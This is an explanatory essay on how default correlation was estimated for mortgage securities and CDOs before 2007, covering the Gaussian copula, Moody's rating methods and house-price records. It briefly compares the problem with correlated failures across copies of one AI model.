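# Estimating credit default correlation from benign historical windows, and the parallel with AI failures

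## Default correlation and why senior securities depend on it

Default correlation measures how strongly borrowers tend to default together. In the years before 2007, a great deal of money depended on it, because banks were selling securities that could lose money only if very many home loans defaulted at once. Analysts couldn't observe the correlation directly, so they inferred it from past records, most of which came from good years. From 2007 onwards, many of the securities they had thought safest lost value together. A company that runs many copies of one AI model now faces a similar problem, because it has to judge from tests and a quiet early period of use whether the copies will fail separately or together. For the credit case, the mathematics has been worked out and the outcome is known.

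### Slicing a pool of loans

A bank that has made several thousand home loans can move them into a separate legal entity, which sells claims on the borrowers' payments. The claims are ranked in slices called tranches, and the holder of a tranche loses money only after losses have used up the tranches below it. Buyers of different tranches therefore take different levels of risk, whereas claims of equal rank would all carry the pool's average risk. A tranche's attachment point is the share of the pool that must be lost before its holder loses anything.

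If a senior tranche has an attachment point of 20 percent and lenders lose 45 cents on each dollar of a defaulted loan, more than 44 percent of the borrowers have to default before the senior holder loses any money. In a pool of thousands, job losses, divorces and illnesses that strike households one at a time will practically never cause that many defaults, but a nationwide fall in house prices might.

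The basic product of this kind was the residential mortgage-backed security (RMBS), a claim on a pool of home loans. Heitfield (2009), in *The Past as Prologue*, puts yearly issuance of RMBS outside the government-sponsored agencies at just under $300 billion in 2001 and $1.2 trillion in 2006. The ABS CDO, a type of collateralized debt obligation, repeated the procedure by pooling asset-backed securities and dividing the pool into new tranches. Before 2007, these pools consisted mostly of RMBS tranches, and a typical one held a hundred or more securities. Some ABS CDOs took on the risk of such securities through credit default swaps (CDS) instead of buying them. A CDS is a contract that pays out if a named borrower or security defaults, and its price, quoted as a yearly spread, rises when traders think default is more likely.

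### Two bonds and a formula

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) illustrates the effect of default correlation with two bonds. Each pays $1 or nothing and has a 10 percent chance of default. A fund buys both and issues a junior claim, which absorbs the first dollar of loss, and a senior claim, which defaults only if both bonds do. If the bonds default independently, the senior claim defaults 1 percent of the time, a tenth as often as either bond. If they always default together, it defaults 10 percent of the time and is no safer than either bond. The junior claim's default probability falls from 19 percent in the first case to 10 percent in the second. The expected loss on the two claims together is 20 cents in both cases, so correlation affects only how that loss is split between them.

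Write p for the default probability of each bond and pDD for the chance that both default. Then

default correlation = (pDD − p²) / (p(1 − p))

This is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two events, each scored 1 if the default happens and 0 if not. The numerator is the excess of joint defaults over what independence would produce, and the denominator is the largest value that excess can take. If the two bonds default together 3 percent of the time, the default correlation is (0.03 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.22. The senior claim is then three times as risky as it would be under independence, and if one bond defaults, the chance that the other does too is 30 percent instead of 10. *Factor Models for Portfolio Credit Risk* (2001) sets those two probabilities beside the coefficient because the coefficient alone gives little sense of the size of the effect.

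One correlation is enough to describe how two bonds default together. A pool of a hundred bonds has 4,950 pairs, and even a correct correlation for every pair would not determine how often forty of the bonds default in the same year. Analysts therefore needed a model to get from pairwise correlations to the whole pool.

### The one-factor model

The standard choice goes back to technical notes that Oldrich Vasicek wrote for the credit-modelling firm KMV in 1987 and 1991. In the later version, Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, starts from a company's assets: the company defaults if, when its loan falls due, the assets are worth less than it owes. Heitfield's version covers loans of any kind and puts a hidden score of credit quality, Y, in the place of asset value. For each borrower

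Y = √ρ X + √(1 − ρ) U

X is the common factor, which is the same for every borrower. Vasicek suggests treating it as an economic index, and for home loans national house prices are the obvious choice. U is the borrower's own luck. X and all the U's are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The square roots keep Y standard normal whatever ρ is, and they make the correlation between any two borrowers' scores equal to ρ, the asset correlation (Heitfield calls it the factor loading).

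A borrower defaults when Y falls below a threshold, which the analyst sets so that the probability of default is p. For p = 10 percent, the threshold is −1.28.

Now hold X fixed. The only thing that still separates one borrower from another is U, and since the U's are independent the defaults are too, each with probability

p(X) = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ X) / √(1 − ρ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. With p at 10 percent and ρ at 0.20, this comes to 2.7 percent in a good year (X = 1), 7.6 percent in a middling one (X = 0), 17.5 percent when X = −1 and 33 percent when X = −2. The middling year lies below the long-run average of 10 percent because a few very bad years pull the average up.

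In a large pool, the law of large numbers brings the actual default rate very close to p(X), so the rate depends almost entirely on the single draw of X. According to the Committee on the Global Financial System's *Ratings in structured finance* (2008), an RMBS tranche in such a model has a default probability of either zero or one once the state of the economy is given. Its rating therefore amounts to a forecast of how likely the economy is to get bad enough for the tranche to default.

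This is called the normal, or Gaussian, copula model. A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one. According to Heitfield, the three largest rating agencies used such models to rate CDOs, and the Basel II capital rules for banks used one as well, though the versions used in practice were considerably more complex than the one above. The approach remained in use after the crisis, and *The Gaussian copula model for portfolio credit risk*, an online chapter, lists commercial and open-source software that still runs it.

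### Asset correlation and default correlation

Asset correlation and default correlation are easy to confuse, but asset correlation is usually much larger. With ρ at 0.20 and p at 10 percent, the chance in the model that two given borrowers both default is 1.72 percent, which makes the default correlation 0.08. If p falls to 1 percent and ρ stays the same, the default correlation shrinks to about 0.02. Even that small correlation makes a joint default more than three times as likely as it would be under independence.

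Risk managers often measured how companies' asset values moved together and used the result directly as the model's ρ. In *Correlation and Asset Correlation in the Structural Portfolio Model*, Frye (2008) objects that this measurement makes no reference to default. It gives the right rate of joint default only if companies default exactly when their assets fall short of their debts, the debts are known in advance, and the correlation stays the same as a company approaches default. Frye doubts all three conditions.

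Papers also use the term "default correlation" for different things. Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, uses it for the correlation between the lengths of time that two borrowers survive before defaulting. Coval and colleagues ran a simulation with what they call a default correlation of 0.20, and they note in a footnote that the correlation between hidden variables controls default correlation in the usual method. Their 0.20 does not seem to be Heitfield's ρ either. For a tranche that attaches at 6 percent, on bonds with a 5 percent default probability and 50 percent recovery, they report a 2.07 percent chance of loss, whereas the one-factor formula with ρ at 0.20 gives about 9 percent for a large pool. A correlation from one paper therefore should not be used in another paper's model without checking what it measures.

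### What pooling removes and what it leaves

Heitfield used the one-factor model to calculate how the chance of large losses changes as a pool grows. In his example, every loan has a 10 percent probability of default, loses 45 percent of its balance if it defaults, and has a ρ of 0.20. He computed the chance that the pool loses more than 10, 15 or 20 percent of its value, first over all possible values of X and then over only the worst 2 percent.

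| Loans in the pool | Conditions | Chance of a loss above 10% | Above 15% | Above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 25 | All | 12.1% | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| 100 | All | 9.5% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Unlimited | All | 9.1% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| 1 | Worst 2% | 41.2% | 41.2% | 41.2% |
| 25 | Worst 2% | 96.2% | 72.2% | 32.3% |
| 100 | Worst 2% | 99.9% | 84.6% | 29.4% |
| Unlimited | Worst 2% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 24.3% |

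Over all conditions, the chance of losing more than 20 percent drops from 10 percent for a single loan to 0.5 percent for an unlimited pool. In the worst conditions, however, pooling raises the chance of a loss above 15 percent from less than even to a certainty, because a single borrower may get through a bad year by luck and an unlimited pool averages that luck out. Heitfield writes in a note to the table that diversification does not reduce the likelihood of tail losses under stress. This is slightly too strong, since the chance of losing more than 20 percent in those conditions is still lower for the unlimited pool (24.3 percent) than for the single loan (41.2 percent). But that is a reduction of less than half, compared with a factor of twenty over all conditions.

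A bigger pool looks safer overall, so sellers put a thinner cushion beneath its senior tranche, which could still earn the same rating. Heitfield compared several exposures that each have roughly a 0.9 percent chance of default, and that an agency rating on default probability alone would therefore have graded the same. They included an ordinary loan, a senior tranche on 25 loans that attaches at 20 percent, and a senior tranche on an unlimited pool that attaches at 18 percent. In the worst 2 percent of conditions, the loan defaults 8 percent of the time, the tranche on 25 loans 32 percent, and the tranche on the unlimited pool 46 percent.

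That 0.9 percent is only as reliable as the ρ used to calculate it. For the tranche that attaches at 18 percent, Heitfield's formula gives a default probability of 0.05 percent when ρ is 0.10, 0.92 percent when ρ is 0.20, and 2.5 percent when ρ is 0.30. If ρ were zero, a very large pool would lose 4.5 percent every year, and the senior holder would never lose anything. The pool's expected loss is 4.5 percent in all of these cases, so an analyst who knew the average loss exactly still could not tell from it which ρ was right. The result is also sensitive to the loans' default probability. If that falls from 10 percent to 5 while ρ stays at 0.20, the tranche's default probability falls to 0.08 percent, nearly as large a change as halving ρ.

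An ABS CDO makes the problem worse because it pools tranches instead of loans. If two very large pools of similar loans are exposed to the same X, tranches with the same attachment point fail at exactly the same value of X. Those tranches have a default correlation of 1, even though the correlation between the loans is only 0.08. Real pools were finite and differed from one another, so the correlation between their tranches was below 1 but still higher than the correlation between the loans. Most of the borrowers' individual risk has already averaged out within each pool, so the tranches carry mainly the shared risk, which a second round of pooling does little to reduce.

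Coval and colleagues get a better result from a second round of pooling because they assume that the pools are unrelated. Two junior claims that each fail 19 percent of the time then yield a new senior claim that fails only 3.6 percent of the time. In their larger simulation, also with unrelated pools, the middle tranche of a CDO made from other CDOs' middle tranches earned a AAA rating. Raising the correlation within each pool from 0.20 to 0.40 lowered that tranche's rating to the single-B range, well into junk, even though the correlation between pools stayed at zero.

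### Benign windows

To estimate ρ from defaults, an analyst needs data in which X, the common factor, varies. A benign window is a period in which X never took a bad value. Suppose X stayed between 0 and 1 for ten years. In Heitfield's example, the default rate would have stayed between 2.7 and 7.6 percent, and an analyst who treated those years as typical would have underestimated both the default probability and ρ. More loans would not have helped, because even a million loans followed over ten years supply only ten yearly values of X. Heitfield calls for data that cover a broad range of economic conditions as well as many borrowers.

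Before 2007, analysts could estimate default correlation from the histories of rated borrowers, from data on house prices and home loans, or from market prices such as credit default swap spreads. These sources covered different borrowers and different periods.

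## Correlation inferred from rating histories and analysts' judgment

Moody's, one of the three large rating agencies, needed a default correlation for every ABS CDO it rated. When it began, almost no asset-backed securities had defaulted, so its first correlations were analysts' guesses. In 2005 it replaced them with estimates based on past rating changes, which were much higher for sectors that had recently been through bad years than for home loans.

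### A pool treated as a few independent bonds

Moody's initially rated ABS CDOs with the binomial expansion technique (BET), which it had developed for pools of corporate and emerging-market debt. The analyst replaced the real pool of correlated bonds with a smaller number of imaginary bonds that defaulted independently. This number, called the diversity score, was lower when the real bonds were more correlated.

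Gary Witt, a former managing director in Moody's CDO group, gave an example in his written testimony to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (*Statement of Gary Witt*, 2010). A CDO holds a hundred BBB bonds of $1 million each, and each bond has a 5 percent chance of defaulting and losing its full value. The senior claim is for $70 million, so it loses money only if defaults exceed $30 million. With a diversity score of 10, the analyst treats the pool as ten independent bonds of $10 million, and the senior claim defaults if four or more of them do. The chance of that is about 0.1 percent, which would earn a rating of about Aa2, two steps below the top. If the same bonds are given a diversity score of 20, the chance falls to about 1 in 30,000, which is clearly Aaa.

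To calculate the diversity score for company bonds, analysts sorted the bonds into about thirty industries and gave each industry at most five points. In 2000 Moody's added a second method for asset-backed securities. Analysts assumed a default correlation for each pair of securities, and the score was the number of independent bonds that would give the same mean and standard deviation of losses as the real pool. In a large pool of identical securities, the score can't exceed 1 divided by the default correlation. A default correlation of 0.14 caps the score at about 7, however many securities the pool holds.

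Matching the mean and standard deviation doesn't match the tail, though. In a large pool, a diversity score of 10 corresponds to a default correlation of 0.10. With that correlation and the same 5 percent default probability, the one-factor model gives about a 1.4 percent chance that more than 30 percent of the pool defaults, which is about fourteen times the BET's answer. Moody's did allow for this by raising its assumed default rates to account for the influence of the overall economy, which it kept out of the diversity score, as Gluck and Remeza (2000) explain in *Moody's Approach to Rating Multisector CDOs*.

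### The first correlations

Structured securities had defaulted so rarely that Moody's could not measure how often they defaulted together. Gluck and Remeza openly say that the agency relied instead on long discussions with its specialist analysts and on "a considerable degree of common sense", and they call the result "more or less a theoretical view". Witt, who joined Moody's the month their paper came out, describes the correlations as "educated guesses". He recalls that Moody's used them, with slight changes, until the second half of 2005.

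Witt's testimony includes a table of these default correlations, which he believed to be accurate for investment-grade securities in 2004 and 2005 but did not offer as definitive. Two securities from the same sector had a default correlation of 0.14 in every sector except commercial mortgages, where it was 0.12. This uniformity suggests that nobody had measured the correlations. For securities from different sectors, the table gives 0.03 for one backed by prime home loans paired with one backed by weaker home loans (later called Alt-A and subprime), and 0.075 for either of them paired with a security backed by credit card debt. Moody's thus treated the two kinds of home loan as less correlated with each other than with credit card debt. That is hard to defend if house prices drive defaults on both kinds of loan, and Witt doesn't explain it. The assumed correlation between home loans and commercial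 mortgages was zero.

At least one of the original figures was based on a calculation. Gluck and Remeza report default correlations of up to 0.40 for BB-rated CDO tranches that were going into another CDO. Moody's obtained these correlations by simulating defaults in the underlying pools, but the analysts still had to assume how much the pools overlapped.

The paper set conditions on the use of its numbers, including a guideline that no more than 20 percent of the underlying loans should come from a single state, with a somewhat higher limit for California, New York and Texas. Moody's also assumed an extremely high correlation between two securities of the same type sold by one issuer in the same year. So the agency had considered regional slumps, careless lenders and bad years of lending. But the state limits do not protect a pool if prices fall in every state at once.

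*The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report (2011), describes the same belief across the industry. The agencies thought that if one mortgage security went bad, a second was very unlikely to go bad at the same time, because good loans in one region would make up for losses in another.

CDO pools were meanwhile becoming less varied. Early pools mixed home loans and commercial mortgages with assets such as aircraft leases, mutual fund fees and loans on manufactured homes. Several of these sectors suffered heavy losses after the attacks of September 2001 and the end of the technology boom. CDO managers then turned to home loans, whose record seemed good and stable, according to *The CDO Machine*. The average diversity score of the riskier ABS CDOs that Moody's rated fell from 17 in 2003 to 14 in 2004. Asset Securitization Report, a trade publication,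 cited Moody's in reporting that some pools had 75 or even 85 percent of their assets in RMBS. Managers chose home loans for their calm record, and a calm record also produces a low estimate of correlation.

### Putting correlation into the model

Witt was worried that the BET's assumption of independence no longer suited such pools, and in August 2004 he published a replacement, the correlated binomial distribution. It keeps the identical imaginary bonds but lets each default raise the chance of the next. If c is the default correlation and p₁ is the default probability of the first bond, then

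pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + (1 − pⱼ) c

where pⱼ₊₁ is the chance that another bond defaults once j bonds are known to have done so. With p₁ at 5 percent and c at 0.10, the second bond's chance is 14.5 percent, the third's 23 percent and the fourth's 31 percent. All four then default about 80 times as often as four independent bonds would. The formula works only for pools of identical bonds, and Mori, Kitsukawa and Hisakado (2006), in *Moody's Correlated Binomial Default Distributions for Inhomogeneous Portfolios*, later extended it to mixed ones.

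Moody's approved the new method for ABS CDOs only where the diversity score was below ten, which was rare. In June 2005 it adopted the normal copula instead. Standard & Poor's (S&P), Fitch and the investment banks were using that model or moving to it, and Moody's had already switched to simulation for CDOs built from credit default swaps. A Moody's vice president told Asset Securitization Report that simulation let analysts look at each name in a pool individually. Witt thought the copula was better than assuming independence but had argued against it, partly because the normal distribution gives too little weight to extreme events. He feared it would make ratings too generous, especially for CDOs of highly rated securities.

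The two approaches came together that September. Xie and Witt (2005), in *Moody's Modeling Approach to Rating Structured Finance Cash Flow CDO Transactions*, set out the procedure:

1. Moody's software, CDOROM, simulates losses on the actual pool with the normal copula, using an assumed asset correlation for every pair of securities.
2. The analyst looks for a single asset correlation that would give a pool of identical bonds the same average loss and the same skew, a measure that depends mostly on rare, very large losses.
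3. The analyst converts that asset correlation into a default correlation and puts it into the correlated binomial, which gives a probability for each number of defaults.
4. A cash-flow model works out what each tranche would lose in each case, and the average loss determines the rating.

Xie and Witt tried this on two hypothetical pools of a hundred securities. The method gave a single asset correlation of 0.24 for the pool with 75 percent RMBS and 0.16 for the pool with 50 percent, so it did respond to concentration. The plain averages over all pairs were lower, at 0.14 and 0.11, because matching the skew gives more weight to the securities that tend to fail together. But the method started from an assumed correlation for each pair, ranging from 0.01 to 0.58 in these pools, and Moody's still had to obtain those correlations another way.

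### Counting rating changes instead of defaults

Moody's began deriving its asset correlations from its record of rating changes, using what it called a Directional Ratings Transition Matrix, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Moody's changes correlation assumptions*. The agency said the old approach had suffered from a lack of default data. Ratings change far more often than securities default, so rating changes give analysts many more events to work with.

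As in the one-factor model, a security defaults when its hidden credit-quality score falls below some level, and an agency is assumed to downgrade it when the score falls below a higher level. The analyst counts how often the ratings of two securities in a sector move in the same direction in the same year and compares this with how often they would if they were independent. The asset correlation is the value of ρ that accounts for the excess.

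In an invented example limited to downgrades, an agency downgrades 0.5 percent of a sector's securities a year in five of ten good years and 1.5 percent a year in the other five. Two securities chosen at random are then downgraded in the same year 0.0125 percent of the time, compared with 0.01 percent under independence, which implies an asset correlation of only 0.03. If the agency downgrades 20 percent in an eleventh year, the estimate rises to about 0.39. If it instead spreads those downgrades over four years, at 5 percent a year, the estimate is only about 0.11. The estimate therefore depends on whether a bad year has happened yet and on how promptly the agency reacts to one.

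Moody's published figures show something like the first of these effects. The table gives Witt's figures for two securities from the same sector. The June 2005 figures are for securities issued a year apart.

| Sector | Default correlation before June 2005 | Asset correlation from June 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial mortgages | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Prime home loans | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Midprime home loans | 0.14 | 0.24 |
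| Credit cards | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Subprime home loans | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Aircraft leases | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Mutual fund fees | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Manufactured housing | 0.14 | 0.47 |

The three sectors at the bottom are the ones that Witt says suffered large credit losses after 2001. Five years earlier, Moody's had seen no reason to treat them differently from home loans. Witt doesn't explain how the agency reached each figure, and the two identical values of 0.40 look more like judgment than measurement. Still, the agency assigned much higher figures to the sectors with recent bad years than to those without them.

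The two columns use different measures, and Witt warns against comparing them directly, but a formula that Xie and Witt give can convert between them. For securities with a 5 percent default probability, which is Witt's figure for BBB bonds, the old default correlation of 0.14 equals an asset correlation of about 0.39. On that basis, the correlations for aircraft leases and mutual fund fees barely changed, the one for manufactured housing rose, and those for home loans fell by about a third or more. The comparison is rough because Moody's assumed higher correlations for securities issued in the same year, but the switch from guesses to data seems to have lowered the correlation for many pairs of home-loan securities.

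The new asset correlations between sectors were very low. Moody's used 0.04 between prime and subprime home-loan securities issued a year apart, and 0.01 between either of these and commercial mortgages.

### The same method on company debt

Three analysts at Fitch, Ahmet Kocagil, Jalal Akhavein and Matthias Neugebauer, tested the method on borrowers with a long history of defaults. Their GlobalCapital paper, *Empirical Asset Correlations*, is undated but probably appeared in 2005, since its data end in 2004. They estimated average asset correlations in several ways, using 7,886 American companies with public ratings from 1970 to 2004 and 1,039 defaults among them.

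| Basis of the estimate | Within an industry | Between industries |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults (four models) | 0.20 to 0.26 | 0.14 to 0.17 |
| Share prices | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Rating changes | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The rating-change model, whose name differs by one letter from that of the model Moody's adopted, gave by far the lowest figures. Its estimates of correlation within an industry were below 0.06 for more than half of the industries. Heitfield's example showed that differences of this size matter a great deal to a senior tranche.

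The article reports the gap without explaining it. A benign window can't be the whole explanation, since the rating records cover thirty-five years and several recessions, and the default counts drew on the same companies and years. Slow or staggered rating changes may contribute, although a five-year horizon should capture much of any delay. Another possibility is that most rating changes follow news about a single company, such as a takeover or a new loan, while defaults cluster in recessions. An analyst who counts every rating change would then mostly measure how companies move together in ordinary times, while a senior tranche's losses depend on how they move together in the worst times.

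Moody's correlation figures for mortgage securities within each home-loan sector were about three times 0.08, but its figures between sectors were close to what the rating-change model gives between industries. For company debt, the Fitch analysts concluded firmly that correlation between industries was not zero, and they got values three times as high as the model's by counting defaults. If something similar held for mortgage securities, Moody's error would have been largest for the correlations between prime, midprime and subprime loans, which it treated as separate sectors although all three depended on house prices.

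The three analysts preferred estimates from market prices. Their preference was not impartial, because Fitch's model for company debt, Vector 2.0, took its correlations from share prices. They acknowledged that share prices also move for reasons unrelated to credit, which probably makes the resulting correlations too high, especially between industries. A pool of home loans has no shares, so share prices could not directly provide a correlation for RMBS.

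Asset Securitization Report's *Research offers new option in debate over CDO correlation* notes that Fitch, Moody's and S&P required different attachment points for CDOs built from credit default swaps because each assessed correlation differently. An investor who compared the three would at least have seen that correlation estimates were in dispute.

### The agencies' case

In 2000, Moody's wrote that it lacked the data to measure default correlation and promised to change its assumptions when it had more. It did so in 2005. Witt believes the new correlations rested on a more systematic study of data than the old ones, mainly because more data was available. Much of the added data covered further calm years for home loans.

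Moody's can also argue that its models became stricter. Witt compared the old and new methods on a pool with a diversity score of 10, a 3.5 percent default probability and 30 percent recovery. For a tranche that attaches at 19 percent, the new method gave a slightly lower expected loss than the old one, 0.0191 percent against 0.0200. At 23 percent it gave a higher one, 0.0067 percent against 0.0037, so such a CDO would have needed a larger loss cushion than before to earn an Aaa rating. The new method was therefore stricter for the riskier ABS CDOs, even though the old figures already include the BET's stress on default rates. At least part of the difference comes from the shape of the new model, which allows for many defaults at once, and both figures at 23 percent are less than a cent per $100. Witt concedes that the change may have lowered standards for CDOs of highly rated securities.

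Gluck and Remeza reserved the right to change the correlations for a pool with too many loans from one place, and Xie and Witt say that the final rating also took account of the legal documents and the CDO's manager. In practice, the rating committee seems to have had limited room for judgment. Witt says that it based its decision largely on the model, which produced about a hundred expected losses for each tranche, and that Moody's had fixed rules for turning those into ratings. Moody's published its method, so others could catch any departure from it. Witt considers this a source of discipline but admits that a published method can also be too restrictive. His group had no research staff of its own and, he says, almost no ability to do meaningful research.

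Witt accepts in hindsight that the correlations of June 2005, like the earlier ones, "should have been higher", but adds that a large increase would have been difficult to justify at the time. Moody's nearly always relied on past data because nobody could dispute them. Its models were built on fairly recent history and assumed that house prices would not fall nationwide.

He also cites the extra yield that investors demanded on Aaa tranches of ABS CDOs. It fell from more than 0.6 percentage points in 2003 to less than 0.3 by June 2005, so buyers were evidently not asking for more protection. This was weak support, because many buyers relied on the ratings. Wing Chau, who ran two firms that managed CDOs, says in *The CDO Machine* that he relied on the agencies and that the stability of their ratings had lulled him and many other investors.

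## House-price and subprime loan records before 2007

Moody's assumed that house prices would not fall nationwide, and they had not done so in the roughly thirty years covered by the usual national record. The records of subprime loans, which went to borrowers with poor credit histories, were much shorter and covered almost only periods of rising prices. Analysts could use price falls in some regions to study how borrowers behave when their homes lose value, but it was much harder to estimate how often prices might fall everywhere at once.

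### Thirty years without a national fall

The federal house-price index, from the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), starts in 1975. Its slowest annual growth was 0.3 percent, in 1991. The Case-Shiller national index starts in 1987. The economist Robert Shiller assembled a series that goes back to 1890 and contains national falls, including one in the early 1930s.

Bank analysts used the shorter records. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2008) reviews what J.P. Morgan, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, UBS and Lehman Brothers wrote about mortgages from 2004 to 2006, and quotes the five banks under aliases. In December 2005, Bank A called the risk of a national decline "remote" because annual price growth had not been negative since at least 1972. Bank E's analysts were less confident. They noted that optimists liked to cite the record since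 1975, in which national prices had fallen in only three quarters and never over a full year, but objected that this was true only before adjusting for inflation, since real prices had fallen many times.

A lender is concerned with the price in dollars, not the real price, because the borrower owes a fixed number of dollars. But Bank E's objection does make the record a less reliable guide to the future. If inflation is 6 percent, homes can lose 5 percent of their real value while their prices still rise by about 1 percent. If inflation is 2 percent, the same real loss means that prices fall by about 3 percent. Inflation was high in the first years of the OFHEO index and low by 2005, so some of the earlier price stability came from high inflation that had since ended.

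In the discussion printed with the paper by Gerardi and colleagues, Jan Hatzius, an economist at Goldman Sachs, recalled that most market analysts he had spoken to refused to believe that American house prices could fall in dollar terms, although national house prices had fallen in other countries.

### Regional falls

In Massachusetts, house prices fell by more than 20 percent between 1988 and 1992, and foreclosures peaked at about 9,300 in 1992. Of the homes bought there in 1990, 4.8 percent eventually ended in foreclosure, compared with less than 1 percent of those bought in any year from 1996 to 2002.

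A national pool of loans would have lost little in such an episode, because prices held up elsewhere. Suppose a pool draws equally on five regions. In each region, 5 percent of borrowers default in an ordinary period and 30 percent do if local prices collapse, which happens in one period out of ten. If the regions collapse independently, a single collapse raises the pool's default rate to only 10 percent. The rate reaches 20 percent only if at least three regions collapse in the same period, and the chance of that is less than 1 percent. If the regions always collapse together, the pool's default rate reaches 30 percent in one period out of ten. The long-run average is 7.5 percent in both cases, and each region's history looks the same.

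The two cases differ only in when the collapses happened, and the American record contained just a few collapses. Because these had come at different times, analysts could reasonably conclude that spreading loans across regions had worked so far. Expecting it to keep working also meant assuming that the next fall in prices would have local causes. Bank A argued that every regional fall had coincided with a deep regional recession and that few economists expected a national recession. But house prices began to fall in 2006, more than a year before the national recession began.

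Subprime loans were also less geographically diversified than they appeared. Gerardi and colleagues point out that Arizona, California, Florida and Nevada accounted for a disproportionate share of subprime lending, and house prices in those states later fell by more than the national average.

### House prices as a common factor

Hillebrand, Sengupta and Xu (2010), in *Temporal Correlation of Defaults in Subprime Securitization*, connect these price records to the asset correlation, ρ. They start from the typical subprime loan, which had a low interest rate for two or three years and a much higher one afterwards. They assume that the borrower needs to refinance before the rate rises and that no lender will agree unless the home has gained enough value. The price change of one home over this initial period is

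home's price change = H + e

where H is the change in a national index and e is the part that affects only that home. The borrower defaults if the sum falls below a threshold, which could be zero. After rescaling, this is the one-factor model, with H in the role of the common factor X, and

ρ = variance of H / (variance of H + variance of e)

So ρ is the national index's share of the variance in house prices, and an analyst who measures the variance of H in a benign window will underestimate ρ. In an invented example, prices grow by 10 percent on average over two years, and a borrower defaults if the home has lost more than 5 percent of its value. The part of price growth specific to each home has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the national part has a standard deviation of 3 points, ρ is 0.08, 7.5 percent of borrowers default on average, and the chance that more than 30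 percent of a large pool defaults is about 0.06 percent. Doubling the standard deviation of the national part to 6 points raises ρ to 0.26 and the average default rate to 9.9 percent. The chance that more than 30 percent of the pool defaults rises to about 5 percent, roughly ninety times as high as before.

Under the model, an investor who held securities from several years was also less diversified than the issue dates suggested. If the initial period is two years, loans made a year apart share one of those years, so their values of H have a correlation of about 0.5 even if each year's price change is independent of the last. In practice, price changes persist. Hillebrand and colleagues simulated 120 monthly pools in which the common factor had a correlation of 0.95 from one month to the next, and the default rates of successive pools were almost as strongly correlated. The overlap also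 limits how much can be learned from a loan record. Five years of lending contain at most two or three separate two-year price changes, and between 2000 and 2004 nearly all of them were increases.

Hillebrand and colleagues' default rule is too simple. Gerardi and colleagues cite evidence that the overwhelming majority of defaults on adjustable-rate subprime loans came long before the first rate rise, so the rise can't have caused most of them. A borrower who loses a job can still avoid default by selling the home or refinancing if the home is worth more than the loan, so house prices play the same role even when the interest rate doesn't change. Hillebrand and colleagues also assumed a ρ of 0.5 in their simulated securities, and even then the senior tranche, which covered the top 70 percent of the pool, lost interest but no principal. Their paper explains how a fall in prices spreads across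 pools, but not how large the senior losses would be.

### The loans in the record

Banks had detailed data on individual subprime loans, but almost all of these loans were made in 1998 or later. Analysts also doubted that loans made before and after 2001 were comparable. In June 2005, Bank A declined to project losses for house-price falls of more than 2.5 percent, because the data behind its model contained no meaningful declines. A Bank E report late that year assumed price growth of 0 to 5 percent in its worst case. Of the 4,826 mortgage-backed securities that S&P had rated BBB between 1978 and 2004, only 1.2 percent had defaulted, and S&P had upgraded over five times as many as it had downgraded.

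Data that track loans rather than borrowers can also make borrowers look safer than they are. If someone refinances twice and then defaults on the third loan, the record contains two successes, which Gerardi and colleagues call "happy endings", and one failure. Rising house prices make refinancing easy, so a boom adds many successful loans to the record without improving borrowers' ability to pay.

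Meanwhile, loans for at least 90 percent of the home's value, or with a second loan on top, rose from roughly 10 percent of new subprime lending in 2000 to more than half in 2006. Loans that combined high borrowing with incomplete proof of income or assets went from almost none in 2001 to nearly 20 percent by the end of 2006. In Massachusetts, the share of subprime loans used to buy a home rather than refinance an existing loan rose from 30 percent in 2001 to 96 percent by 2006. Average credit scores improved slightly over these years, which analysts took as a sign that the market was maturing.

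Some of the change was hard to see. Borrowers whose reported debt was exactly 80 percent of the home's value defaulted more often than those who reported slightly more or less, yet lenders charged them no extra interest. Gerardi and colleagues suspect many of them had second loans missing from the data. In the published discussion, the economist Austan Goolsbee added that some buyers had lied about planning to live in the home.

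Gerardi and colleagues tested whether the new mix of loans explained the rise in defaults. They estimated a default model on two million loans from 1999 to 2004 and applied it to 1.5 million loans from 2005 and 2006. In the first group, 4.60 percent had defaulted within twelve months. The model predicted 4.55 percent for the second group, but 9.28 percent defaulted. On this evidence, the observable features of the new loans explain almost none of the increase.

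Those features were still risky. Among loans made in 2002, those that were large relative to the house's value defaulted at about the same rate as the rest, because rising prices soon gave the borrowers equity. Among loans made in 2006, such loans defaulted much more often than the rest. The early record included risky loans, but rising prices hid their risk, so a model fitted to it gave their features too little weight. Nicholas Souleles, an economist who commented on the paper, noted that it tested only a few combinations of weaknesses and therefore gives a lower bound on how much lending standards contributed. The paper acknowledges that its models often predict too few defaults and that its results can't distinguish between a hidden decline in standards and a flaw in its treatment of prices as the cause.

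### Forecasting from the position of 2005

Gerardi and colleagues split the growth in foreclosures into two parts. With f for foreclosures, p for house prices and t for time,

df/dt = (df/dp) × (dp/dt)

The first term on the right is the sensitivity of foreclosures to house prices, and the second is the path of those prices. An analyst could have been wrong about either. To test the first, the four economists estimated models with data through 2004 and then supplied the house prices that actually followed. Any remaining error would come from the sensitivity or from something missing from the model.

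Their first dataset came from First American LoanPerformance, whose records of securitized loans the industry widely used. Each month, a loan in their model could default, end through refinancing or sale, or continue, with probabilities that depended mainly on the size of the debt relative to the home's current value. The model predicted that 7.9 percent of loans made in 2004 and 9.3 percent of those made in 2005 would default within 36 months, an increase of 18 percent. The real increase was far larger, because the model predicted too many defaults for 2004 and too few for 2005. The model was better at predicting the direction of change. Besides the rise in defaults, it predicted that the share of loans paid off early would drop from 68 to 57 percent, which would leave more loans exposed for longer.

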